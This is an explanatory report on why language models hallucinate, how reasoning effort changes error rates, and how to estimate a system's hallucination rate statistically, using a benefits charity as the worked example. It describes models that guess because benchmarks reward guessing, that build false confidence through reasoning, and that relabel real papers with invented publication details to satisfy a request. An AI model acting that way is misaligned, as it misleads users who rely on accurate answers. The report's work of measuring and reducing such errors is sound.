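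Miao and Kearns also measured errors on prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" separately from errors in free text. When they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training, hallucination in one model's free text fell by about 40%, while its errors on prompted facts stayed about the same. The two rates can therefore change separately, so a good score on short questions doesn't guarantee accurate free text. The models were tiny by current standards, and the best time to repeat examples differed between types of model.

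Facts that appear only once in the training data do not explain every hallucination. Publications usually appear in many places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores exact titles less reliably than a database does.

### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

On HalluHard's short questions, models abstained more often about invented things than about real but obscure ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced the computations inside Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, suggests a reason. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model has a default circuit for declining to answer. Internal signals for familiar things suppress this circuit, so the model answers.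 If a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the particular fact, it may make one up.

The researchers tested this by changing the signals. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a person they had invented, but began to hallucinate when they added signals of familiarity, as IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues found similar signals. Strengthening or weakening these could make a model refuse questions about things it knew or invent details about things it didn't. They identified the signals in a pretrained model, but these also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training had probably reused something the model had already learned.

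This is strong evidence that a signal of familiarity can cause hallucination in these models, but it doesn't show how many everyday hallucinations the signal causes. The signal may matter more in long answers, because a biography of a moderately famous person makes dozens of claims about someone whose name the model recognises, and the signal may suppress refusal for all of them.

### Tests that reward guessing

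Post-training could in principle teach models to abstain whenever they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because the main benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while an abstention earns zero. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess.

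"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench grades replies to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. An "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some hallucinations can earn 5 or 6. Models therefore have an incentive to guess on open-ended tests too.

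In a new run of SimpleQA, o4-mini was again more accurate than GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%) but made far more errors. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini also guessed and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%).

One proposal is to state the scoring in the question, for example by telling the model that a wrong answer loses one point, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. Stating this penalty raised Grok 4's average score on SimpleQA from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

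The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four models: ask each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. It reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy; Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%. A developer that judged the safeguard by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the one-point penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score. According to the article, it also helped when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which is a different method.

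Stating the penalty did not make the models abstain often enough. When each wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The argument that accuracy scores reward guessing is sound. The experiment shows that changing the scoring can change which models do better, but not how much hallucination would fall if the popular benchmarks changed. Developers can already reward abstention in their own training, and the low rates on AA-Omniscience in late 2026 suggest that some do. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious an error would be.

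Some benchmarks now take a model's confidence into account. Artificial Analysis includes it in the main score of its Decision Index, where a wrong answer given with complete certainty earns 0 out of 100 and one given with 50% confidence earns 37.5. Confidence scoring is harder to apply to long answers, because a model can leave out a doubtful detail, and the grader then has to decide whether the omission was sensible caution or a gap in the answer.

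### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several theoretical results suggest that some errors are unavoidable in models that can give a wide range of answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), who studied models that go beyond repeating their training text. For broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce the full range of valid ones. *Calibrated language models must hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, reaches a similar conclusion for calibrated models.

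In their summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They accept that no model will answer every question correctly, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and they expect a well-trained assistant to be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it should abstain where its training text would have given an answer.

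The two positions are mathematically compatible. A model can avoid errors by giving up some valid answers, and how many it has to give up depends on how well it can recognise what it doesn't know. The experiments on familiar names show that this recognition can fail. The loss can be large, as with the 13 points of accuracy that Grok 4 lost when it abstained on inconsistent answers. But it isn't fixed, since Gemini 4 Carbon gave very few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience and still got many of the questions right.

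The theory therefore gives no reason to accept a particular hallucination rate as the best a model can do. In a long answer, unlike a one-line answer, a model can also leave out the details it is unsure of and keep the rest, which is often more useful to the reader than a refusal.

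## Whether more reasoning lowers the rate

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reported that o3, the company's new reasoning model, hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people.

| Model | PersonQA: right | PersonQA: hallucinated | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
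| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI attributed o3's higher hallucination rate to its making more claims overall, which produced more accurate claims as well as more false ones. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation if the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions. In that case, o1 answered 63% of the questions and o3 answered 92%. The share answered correctly rose by 12 points, and the share answered incorrectly rose by 17. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* (2025), a blog post, gives the same explanation and reports that o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing power per answer, hallucinated about as often as o3.

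Comparisons with o1 do not show that reasoning causes hallucination, because o1 is also a reasoning model. The evidence is unsettled on whether training a model to reason raises its hallucination rate. There is better evidence on whether a given model hallucinates more when it reasons for longer, and the effect depends on the task. Extra reasoning helps when the model can work out or check the answer in steps, but does little when the model lacks the necessary fact.

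### Models trained to reason

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training a model on worked examples and then rewarding answers that a program can verify may reduce hallucination, while using only one of these steps tends to increase it. Researchers still disagree about whether models trained with both steps hallucinate more than ordinary ones.

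In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 23 models on things that don't exist. They created more than 62,000 names by recombining parts of real ones (turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", for example) and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked the models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. A judge model classified each reply as abstaining or not, and every reply that didn't abstain counted as a hallucination. This misses some errors. Of 64 abstentions the researchers checked by hand, 11 contained a false claim about something else.

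The reasoning models did worse overall. When asked where an invented term came from, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated in 59% of replies, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B did so in 73% at low reasoning effort. Five of the six non-reasoning models in the main comparison had rates of 44% or less, but the sixth, Gemma 3 12B, reached 85%.

This is weak evidence about reasoning training, because the models differ in many other ways. The grouping is also questionable, because Jung and Gonen leave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 8B out of the reasoning group, although both can reason before answering. On the same question, their rates were 31% and 3%, respectively.

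It is unclear whether raising GPT-OSS-20B's effort from low to medium lowered its rate on that question. The measured rate fell from 73% to 44%, but the 44% covers only the quarter of replies that the model finished before running out of tokens. Depending on how the others would have ended, the rate could have been anything from 11% to 86%. The result is firmer for questions about what an invented term means. The model finished 80% of those replies at medium effort, and even if all the unfinished ones had been hallucinations, its rate would have been 53%, slightly below the 55% at low effort. More reasoning therefore didn't raise the rate on those questions, but this is one small model at two levels of effort.

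### Turning reasoning on and turning it up

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, ran a broader test of effort on 14 reasoning models, which answered short questions without search. For some of the models, they also compared a small amount of reasoning with none or almost none. The table shows four of these comparisons on SimpleQA. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

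| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Almost none | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | Low | 41% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | Almost none | 15% | 82% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | 22% | 41% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 13% | 29% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Low | 22% | 48% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23% | 38% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Low | 26% | 46% | 64% |

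A little reasoning made both GPT-5 models much more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more questions with reasoning on, so the share of all questions it got wrong rose by 19 percentage points, but the share of its answers that were wrong hardly changed.

Raising reasoning effort further rarely improved accuracy and often increased hallucination. Between the lowest and highest settings, the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly rose by 9 points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B, but fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini. Most of these changes came from how often the models attempted an answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new hallucinations were on questions it had declined at low effort. On 93% of the questions where Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating, it abstained rather than answering correctly.

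The written reasoning suggests how a model becomes more confident in a guess. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", mentioned a list on a website it could not open, and then wrote that it was "fairly sure", but the year was wrong. The model's wrong answers appeared earlier in its reasoning at high effort, on average 17% of the way through, compared with 46% at low effort. The rest of the reasoning often repeated the answer and added invented support.

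GPT-OSS-20B therefore hallucinated more with extra reasoning effort on SimpleQA, but less when asked what invented terms meant. The instructions may explain some of this difference. Zhao, Hooi and Ng told the model to answer only if it was sure, so it abstained often at low effort and could become less cautious with more. Jung and Gonen gave no such instruction. The model may also be more likely to come up with a plausible answer when asked about a real person than when asked about an invented term.

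*Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, found that GPT-OSS models used more tokens on questions they got wrong, yet did better overall at high reasoning effort. Hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the longer reasoning didn't necessarily cause the errors.

On HalluHard's long legal answers, too, turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5.2's rate, but raising the effort further didn't do so consistently.

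### Missing facts and facts that are hard to recall

Reasoning can't recover a fact that left no trace in the model. Zhao, Hooi and Ng express this as a limit on accuracy. Suppose a question has $m$ equally likely answers and the trained model holds an amount of information $I$ about which is right. Without search, and however long the model reasons,

$$\Pr[\text{not correct}] \;\ge\; 1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log m}$$

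For a birthday the model never saw, $I=0$ and $m=365$, so the model must fail to give the right answer at least 88% of the time. An abstention counts as a failure here, so the formula limits accuracy but doesn't imply that the model must hallucinate. The hallucination rate rises if longer reasoning leads the model to answer more often without being right more often.

However, models have stored many of the facts they fail to give. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, including reversed ones. For example, a model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first show, but not which famous band played its first show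 at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them, and with reasoning they failed on 11% to 12%. Reasoning helped the models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. It helped most with obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20 percentage points on the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and 11 on the most-viewed.

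This explains why a little reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA and more reasoning added little. Once the model has recalled what it can, only facts it lacks remain, and further reasoning does little to supply them. The storage figures are probably much lower for material less widely copied than Wikipedia, such as minor court rulings or a company's internal rules, so reasoning would recover less there.

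Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning let models answer simple factual questions they otherwise could not, but that inventing a related fact along the way made a wrong final answer more likely. The researchers improved accuracy by favouring reasoning that contained no invented facts, which requires some way of checking the intermediate facts.

Longer reasoning can lower the rate when the model can search, because it can then bring in new information. Zhao, Hooi and Ng gave GPT-5-mini 200 questions about facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut the share of questions it answered wrongly from 17% to 8%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 points.

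### Answers that a model can work out

Some questions contain everything needed to answer them, so missing knowledge matters less. *HalluWorld* tests models on such questions using small artificial worlds in which a program tracks the true state at every step. In its grid worlds, a model reads descriptions of rooms, objects and doors, then answers questions about them. Some questions are about what is in view now or was in view earlier. Causal questions are about what will happen next, such as which squares will still be passable as a flood advances one row per step. For others, the right answer may be that the evidence is insufficient. The table shows the share of questions answered wrongly.

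| Model | Effort | Causal | In view | Seen earlier | Uncertain | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 24.5% | 0.3% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 25.9% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 25.3% | 0.4% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 24.7% | 0.3% | 5.5% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 19.7% | 2.8% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 25.0% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 1.3% | 8.1% |
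| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Medium | 24.0% | 1.1% | 6.2% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 25.9% | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maximum | 27.1% | 2.5% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 8.1% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, which got about a quarter of causal questions wrong at every level. Sonnet 4.6 got worse, with 19.7% of causal questions wrong without reasoning and 27.1% at maximum effort. Most of that increase came from turning reasoning on rather than from raising the effort level. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate states.

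The chess questions gave the opposite result. GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of them wrong without reasoning and 0.3% with it. One type of question lists between 25 and 88 moves, shows no board, and asks how many pieces one side has lost. The model got 85% of these wrong without reasoning and none wrong with it. The comparison is a little unfair, because models without reasoning could write only 256 tokens, while reasoning models had another 16,000 to work through the problem. Without the reasoning setting, a model might have done much better if it had room to write out its steps in the answer.

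Reasoning probably helped so much more in chess because the rules are fixed and familiar, so a model can check each move before going on to the next. In the grid world, a model can start from the wrong rule, and then careful reasoning doesn't help much. Two of the nine causal levels require the model to infer an unstated rule, such as whether a gate locks again when someone removes the key, and two others contain a notice that gives false information.

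The benchmark's most realistic questions are about records of software work, up to 60,000 characters long. On these questions, Sonnet 4.6 improved with every increase in effort, from 20.8% wrong without reasoning to 13.8% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 fell from 13.6% wrong without reasoning to 5.1% at low effort, and its best result was 3.4% at high effort. Reasoning helped least on questions that the evidence didn't settle, where GPT-5.5 was wrong 19% of the time without reasoning, 23% at medium effort and 16% at high effort. There were only about a hundred of these questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

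### Errors that are harder to spot

Reasoning also affects what kind of mistake a model makes. Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. This was difficult because computer science researchers mostly publish at conferences. The prompt required the models to fill in every field and did not allow "I don't know". The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other three rows.

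| What the model gave | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium effort | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real paper that was not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| A real paper relabelled as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| An invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| A real journal article | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

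Reasoning roughly doubled relabelling in both models. Niimi concludes that models without reasoning break the requirement but keep to the facts, while models with reasoning distort the facts to comply. But even without reasoning, only 56% of GPT-5.2's references and 63% of Gemini's were accurate in every detail. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's figure to 66% and lowered Gemini's to 49%. It also made both models much better at finding real journal articles, which the user had asked for.

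The relabelled papers are still a serious problem because they are hard to detect. If a model offers a correctly labelled conference paper, the reader can see from the reference that it breaks the requirement. A title search usually exposes an invented paper, but not a relabelled one, because its title and authors are real. In one example, GPT-5.2 or Gemini took Autoformer, a paper from the NeurIPS conference, and placed it in an IEEE journal with an invented volume, issue and page range. To catch this, the reader has to check the publication details too. Niimi gives a legal example, in which a user asks for binding precedent and the model presents a real lower-court ruling as a Supreme Court decision.

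Letting the model return fewer than ten references or leave a field blank might reduce this distortion. Niimi recommends giving models options like these but didn't test whether they work.

### The newest models

Results for late-2026 models suggest that the highest effort settings still add little on factual questions. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 77% at high effort and 79% at maximum on the current version of AA-Omniscience. The model answered about 13% of all questions wrongly at high effort and about 12% at maximum, a difference that rounding could explain.

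On an earlier version of the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. Gemini 4 Carbon achieved its 4% hallucination rate at medium effort. These comparisons don't include settings with little or no reasoning, where the older models changed most. Someone already running Fable 5.2 at high effort could expect raising it further to reduce wrong answers only slightly, if at all, and would probably gain more by giving the model a source to consult.

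## Estimating the rate for one's own use

A published hallucination rate describes one system on one set of questions, and people who use a model at work will ask different ones. Anyone who plans to rely on a model therefore has to estimate the rate for their own use. They need to decide which errors count, draw a sample of real cases, run it through the exact system that people will use, and grade the answers. They should then report the rate with an interval that reflects sampling error.

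Suppose a British charity wants its advisers to put clients' questions about welfare benefits to a model that can search official guidance.

### Choosing the errors and the cases

The charity first has to decide which errors would hurt its clients. Telling a family in England to claim the Scottish Child Payment, which only families in Scotland can get, could delay a claim they are entitled to make. Getting the name of a government office slightly wrong would do little harm. The charity might count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false or unsupported claim about who can get a benefit, how much it pays or when to apply. The rate would then be the share of all questions that received such an answer, with abstentions and missing warnings reported separately. The charity should write these rules before anyone sees the answers, because people may be tempted to excuse a borderline error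 once the result depends on it.

The cases should be a random sample of real questions from advisers. Before launch, the charity can take them from its emails and phone records. It should remove names but leave in the spelling mistakes, missing details and mistaken assumptions, since the system will have to deal with those. If advisers usually ask follow-up questions, the sample should consist of whole conversations.

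Developers often improve a prompt by looking at the errors it produces. They then need a new sample to estimate the rate, because they have fitted the prompt to the old one.

### Testing the whole system

The hallucination rate depends on the whole system, including the exact model version, the standing instructions in its prompt, the documents it can search, and settings such as reasoning effort. Search alone halved Claude Opus 4.5's published average rate on HalluHard, so a test without the charity's search tool would be a poor guide to how often the finished product hallucinates.

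A trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, led to a dispute about this. From February 2026, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims circulating online, just before publishing articles that debunked them. They found 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models said an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight was real.

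The reporters used an API, which lets software send requests directly to a model. OpenAI replied that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that giving the model links to social media posts instead of the images affected the results. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

Both companies had a point, because the reporters had not tested the products that most people use. But Google's retest is weak evidence that the website would have done better at the time, because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, and Full Fact had already seen models start giving correct answers once its articles were online. The 39 errors can't be turned into a rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions the reporters asked.

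The benefits charity can avoid this dispute by testing through the same software its advisers will use and recording the date and every setting.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose graders find no errors in $n$ independent cases. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

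A hundred cases without an error are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases if graders find no errors, and more if they find any.

| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The charity should choose the number of cases in advance. If it kept adding cases until the limit fell below its target, it would pass too many bad systems.

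A system needs a true rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing. If its rate is 1 in 2,000, half the target, it will get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it will do so 74% of the time.

HalluHard's human graders checked about 12 claims an hour. At that pace, grading 3,000 answers with one claim each would take 250 hours.

Fewer cases are enough when errors are common and a rough figure will do. If graders find errors in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers, an approximate 95% interval is

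$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 80 errors in 1,000 answers, the formula gives a rate of 8%, with an interval from 6.3% to 9.7%. Halving its width takes four times as many cases. The formula fails when there are only a few errors (with none, it gives an interval of zero width), so the limits in the table are better for very low rates.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

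Running 500 questions four times is much easier than finding 2,000 different questions, but it provides less information because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

The usual measure of this is the correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if the result of one run says nothing about the next and 1 if all runs of a prompt always give the same result. With an overall error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.6, a prompt that has failed once has a 63% chance of failing on another run. If $k$ prompts each have $m$ runs, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise rate is

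$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{500\times 4}{1+3\times 0.6} \approx 714$$

When answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, 2,000 answers to 500 prompts give about as much precision as 714 independent answers. For a rate of 8%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, not the 1.2 points calculated by treating all 2,000 as independent. Running the same prompts more times would hardly help, because the precision can never exceed that of about 833 independent answers.

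If none of the 2,000 runs contains an error, the correlation can't be estimated because the results don't vary. The safe choice is to count only the 500 prompts, which gives an upper limit of 0.6%. Claims in the same answer and answers in the same conversation need similar care because errors tend to cluster there too.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a judge model does the grading, the measured rate includes its mistakes. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags. Specificity, $c$, is the share of good answers that it passes. If the true hallucination rate is $r$, the judge correctly flags a share $rs$ of all answers and wrongly flags a share $(1-r)(1-c)$, so the observed rate $q$ is

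$$q = rs + (1-r)(1-c) = r(s+c-1) + (1-c)$$

Solving for $r$ gives the corrected rate:

$$r = \frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For an observed rate of 8%, a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, it gives

$$r = \frac{0.08+0.95-1}{0.85+0.95-1} = \frac{0.03}{0.80} = 3.75\%$$

The true rate is less than half the observed one. Of 1,000 answers, about 37 or 38 are hallucinated, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags about 48 of the good answers, or 5% of them, so most of its 80 flags are false alarms. The measured rate would therefore be 5% even for a system that never hallucinated.

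To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people grade a random sample of the system's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of the answers they marked as hallucinated that the judge also flagged, and specificity is the share of the answers they passed that the judge also passed. The sample has to come from the charity's own cases, because a judge that does well on biographies may do badly on benefit rules.

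When hallucinations are rare, the corrected rate depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. In the example, changing the sensitivity to 0.75 or 0.95 moves the corrected rate only to 4.3% or 3.3%, while changing the specificity to 0.93 or 0.97 moves it to 1.3% or 6.1%. If people passed 200 answers and the judge passed 190 of them, the specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to about 6%, even before allowing for sampling error in the 8% flag rate. At a specificity of 91%, the formula gives a negative number, which means false alarms alone could account for all the flags.

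It is often better to have people check every answer the judge flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. In the example, they would check the 80 flagged answers and confirm about 32. If they also checked 300 of the other 920 and found two hallucinations, the estimated rate would be

$$\frac{32}{1000} + \frac{920}{1000}\times\frac{2}{300} \approx 3.8\%$$

This takes 380 human checks and has a margin of error of about one and a half percentage points. It doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity, but it assumes that the human graders are right. Human graders can disagree, as HalluHard's sometimes did, so a second grader should check doubtful answers.

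### Getting it right every time

An average rate can hide questions that a system sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If the charity's model fails on a common question one time in ten, a test that includes it once will probably miss the problem, but advisers who ask it 50 times a month will get about five wrong answers. Repeated runs reveal such questions, though they add little to the precision of the average. They measure every-time reliability, the share of tasks that a model gets right on all repeated attempts.

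*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November, measured this on tasks that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly four times out of four. The models could not search the web or run code.

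Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. When every attempt and variant had to be right, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%, so they could do the tasks but not consistently. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model passed 18.6% of families.

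Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right on about 70% of families:

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

Its actual score of 92.4% was much higher, so its errors must have clustered in a few families. Someone deploying a model may therefore be able to identify the kinds of question it answers unreliably and send them elsewhere.

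These scores are not hallucination rates, because the exam covers simple errors of all kinds, including miscounting and failing to follow instructions. The exam also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the top five models' scores.

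The exam is weak evidence about the charity's text-only system because most of the remaining failures were visual. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the prompts include an image and that visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. The charity can still copy the exam's method. It could write three rewordings of each of 100 common questions, run the original and each rewording four times, and report the share of questions whose 16 answers contain no errors.

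The exam's intervals also account for the similarity between variants. Rojas explains that DeepMind's researchers drew families at random from the original set 10,000 times, with some families appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the score each time. The spread of those scores gives the interval. Because each draw includes or excludes a whole family, the method doesn't require estimating a correlation first. The charity could do the same with its 100 questions.

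### Answers that change between days

A test might be run in one afternoon, but a deployed system has to work for months. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, looked at how chatbots' answers change over time. Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. People then graded repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

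Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a project that scored factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, balance on civic questions, and consistency. It defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when someone asks the question in different ways.

The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, and in one of these a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, models presented old information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Both errors would matter a great deal to the benefits charity.

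The study is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. Each model answered 22 questions daily for ten weeks, giving 1,540 answers, but if answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.6, these would be worth only about 36 independent cases. Full Fact also chose the questions for their public importance, so they are not a random sample of what people ask.

An answer can change from one day to the next because the software picks words partly at random, because the developer has changed the model, or because a search has found new material. Some answers in Full Fact's earlier trial seem to have changed because of new search material. Every model that had labelled the Ryanair picture real labelled it correctly after the fact check appeared. Grok's answers also stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then included the false claim that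 he was not the mayor.

Asking the same question five times a day instead of once would make these causes easier to separate. If the answers vary as much within a day as between days, random word choice is probably enough to explain it. If all five are right on Sunday and all five are wrong on Monday, something in the system or its sources has probably changed.

### What makes an estimate invalid

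A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for differences between the system or questions tested and those in real use. These differences can cause much larger errors in the estimate than chance does.

A developer can update a model without changing its name or telling customers. Full Fact noted that it couldn't tell which version of a chatbot people were using in apps or online. An estimate made before an update applies only to the old version. Where the supplier offers a fixed, dated version, the charity should use it and repeat the test before moving to a new one. Otherwise, it can keep a few hundred test questions and rerun them regularly as part of its monitoring after release. People need to read only the answers whose meaning has changed.

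Test questions are often easier than real ones, especially if staff write them. An expert writing a question about housing costs will naturally include the client's age, income and address, while a busy adviser may leave one out. Suppose the model gets 2% of complete questions wrong and 15% of incomplete ones, and 30% of real questions are incomplete. A test made only of complete questions would give a rate of 2%, but the rate in use would be

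$$0.7\times 2\% + 0.3\times 15\% = 5.9\%$$

Discarding questions because graders can't agree on the right answer has a similar effect, since the model often struggles with those questions too. The charity should report how many it discarded. The mix of questions can also change after launch, as advisers come to trust the system and use it for harder cases.

The overall error rate can be low even when the rate on a rare topic is high. Suppose 3% of the charity's questions come from clients in Northern Ireland, and the model gets 20% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 1.6%. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include about 30 from Northern Ireland, with about six errors among them. Six errors would be enough to raise concern, but the true rate for those clients could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Even if all 30 answers were right, the 3/n rule would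 only show that the rate was below about 10%.

The charity should therefore decide in advance which groups and topics matter and draw extra cases from each. With 300 questions from Northern Ireland, it could estimate a 20% rate to within about five percentage points. It should publish that rate separately and weight those questions in the overall rate by their 3% share of real use, since counting every case equally would make the system look worse than it is.

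## Deciding when the system answers, abstains or refers the case to a person

To decide which answers to hold back, the benefits charity needs an estimate of the chance that each answer is right and a cut-off below which the system abstains or refers the question to a specialist. An overall hallucination rate doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Setting the cut-off

Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, a referral costs $r$, a right answer costs nothing, and the system's answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Answering then costs $(1-p)L$ on average, which is less than the cost of a referral when

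$$(1-p)L < r \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad p > 1-\frac{r}{L}$$

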